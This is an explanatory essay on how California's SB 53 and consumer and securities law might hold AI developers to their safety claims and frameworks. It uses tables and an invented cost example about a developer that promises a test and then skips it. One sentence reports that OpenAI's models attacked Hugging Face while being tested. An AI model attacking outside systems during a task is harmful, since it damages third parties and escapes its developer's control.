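Suppose a developer tells customers, "We test every model before release," and "Safety is our priority." Last year it released twenty models and tested all but one, an update it rushed out to match a competitor.

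| | "We test every model before release" | "Safety is our priority" |
|---|---|---|
| What would disprove it? | One released model with no test | Perhaps a record of managers overruling safety staff, but one rushed launch is hardly enough |
| Consumer law | A good case, if the claim mattered to customers | Probably puffery, though Florida is challenging a similar phrase |
| SB 53 | Applies if the claim is about tests for catastrophic risk | Probably too vague |
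| Investors | Possible, if executives knew about the missing test and the share price fell when it came out | Weak, as with Hewlett-Packard's code of ethics |

The developer could still defend the first claim by saying that an update is not a new model, much as Google said that an experimental version of Gemini did not yet need a model card. That defence becomes much harder if the developer's framework defines "model" to include updates, for the same reason that "Level 4" was riskier for Cruise than "fully driverless".

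Testing all twenty models wouldn't make the claim legally safe either. If each test lasted ten minutes, the claim would be literally true but could still mislead customers. The claim also doesn't cover what happens during the tests. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, and another developer could have a similar accident without making the claim false.

### Binding a company to its own framework

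SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover ten subjects, including how the developer uses outside evaluators and manages risks from internal use. The law largely lets the developer decide how strict to be. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that the standard requires little more than adopting a plan of one's choice and being honest about it.

In an invented example of what such a rule might do, a developer is deciding whether to promise a demanding safety test. Promising the test would earn it $5 million in goodwill, and a vaguer promise would earn it $2 million. If it promises the test and skips it, the public has a 10 percent chance of finding out, which would cost the developer $5 million in lost trust plus any fine.

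| | If the test costs $2 million | If the test costs $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Promise the test and run it | +$3 million | −$15 million |
| Promise it and skip it, with a $1 million fine | +$4.4 million | +$4.4 million |
| Promise it and skip it, with a $50 million fine | −$0.5 million | −$0.5 million |
| Make the vaguer promise | +$2 million | +$2 million |

With the small fine, the developer profits most by breaking its promise, whatever the test costs. With the large fine, it keeps its promise if the test is cheap, but makes the vaguer promise if the test is expensive. In that last case, the public has an accurate idea of what the developer will do, but nobody runs the test.

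SB 53 also lets developers weaken an existing framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic weakened its framework soon after the law took effect, but OpenAI had weakened its own before the law existed, so the law may not have been the cause.

The law may also discourage caution. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the "High" level for cybersecurity but treated it as "High". The Midas Project then based its complaint on that rating. A company that expects such a complaint may wait for definitive evidence before rating a model "High".

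A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, raises the related worry that developers will avoid talking about catastrophic risk. They can't avoid it entirely, because the law requires large developers to publish a framework and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The pressure to stay silent mainly affects voluntary statements, such as an executive's interview or a researcher's blog post, and the good-faith exception should protect most honest ones.

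Minimum standards would make it harder for a company to escape liability by promising less. The state could, for example, require certain tests whether or not a company's framework includes them. But AEI argues that AI changes faster than detailed rules can, and that transparency is the right place to start. One choice California faces as it puts the law into practice is how detailed frameworks should be, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. More detail would help even without stricter standards, because a company that broke a promise would find it harder to call the promise ambiguous.
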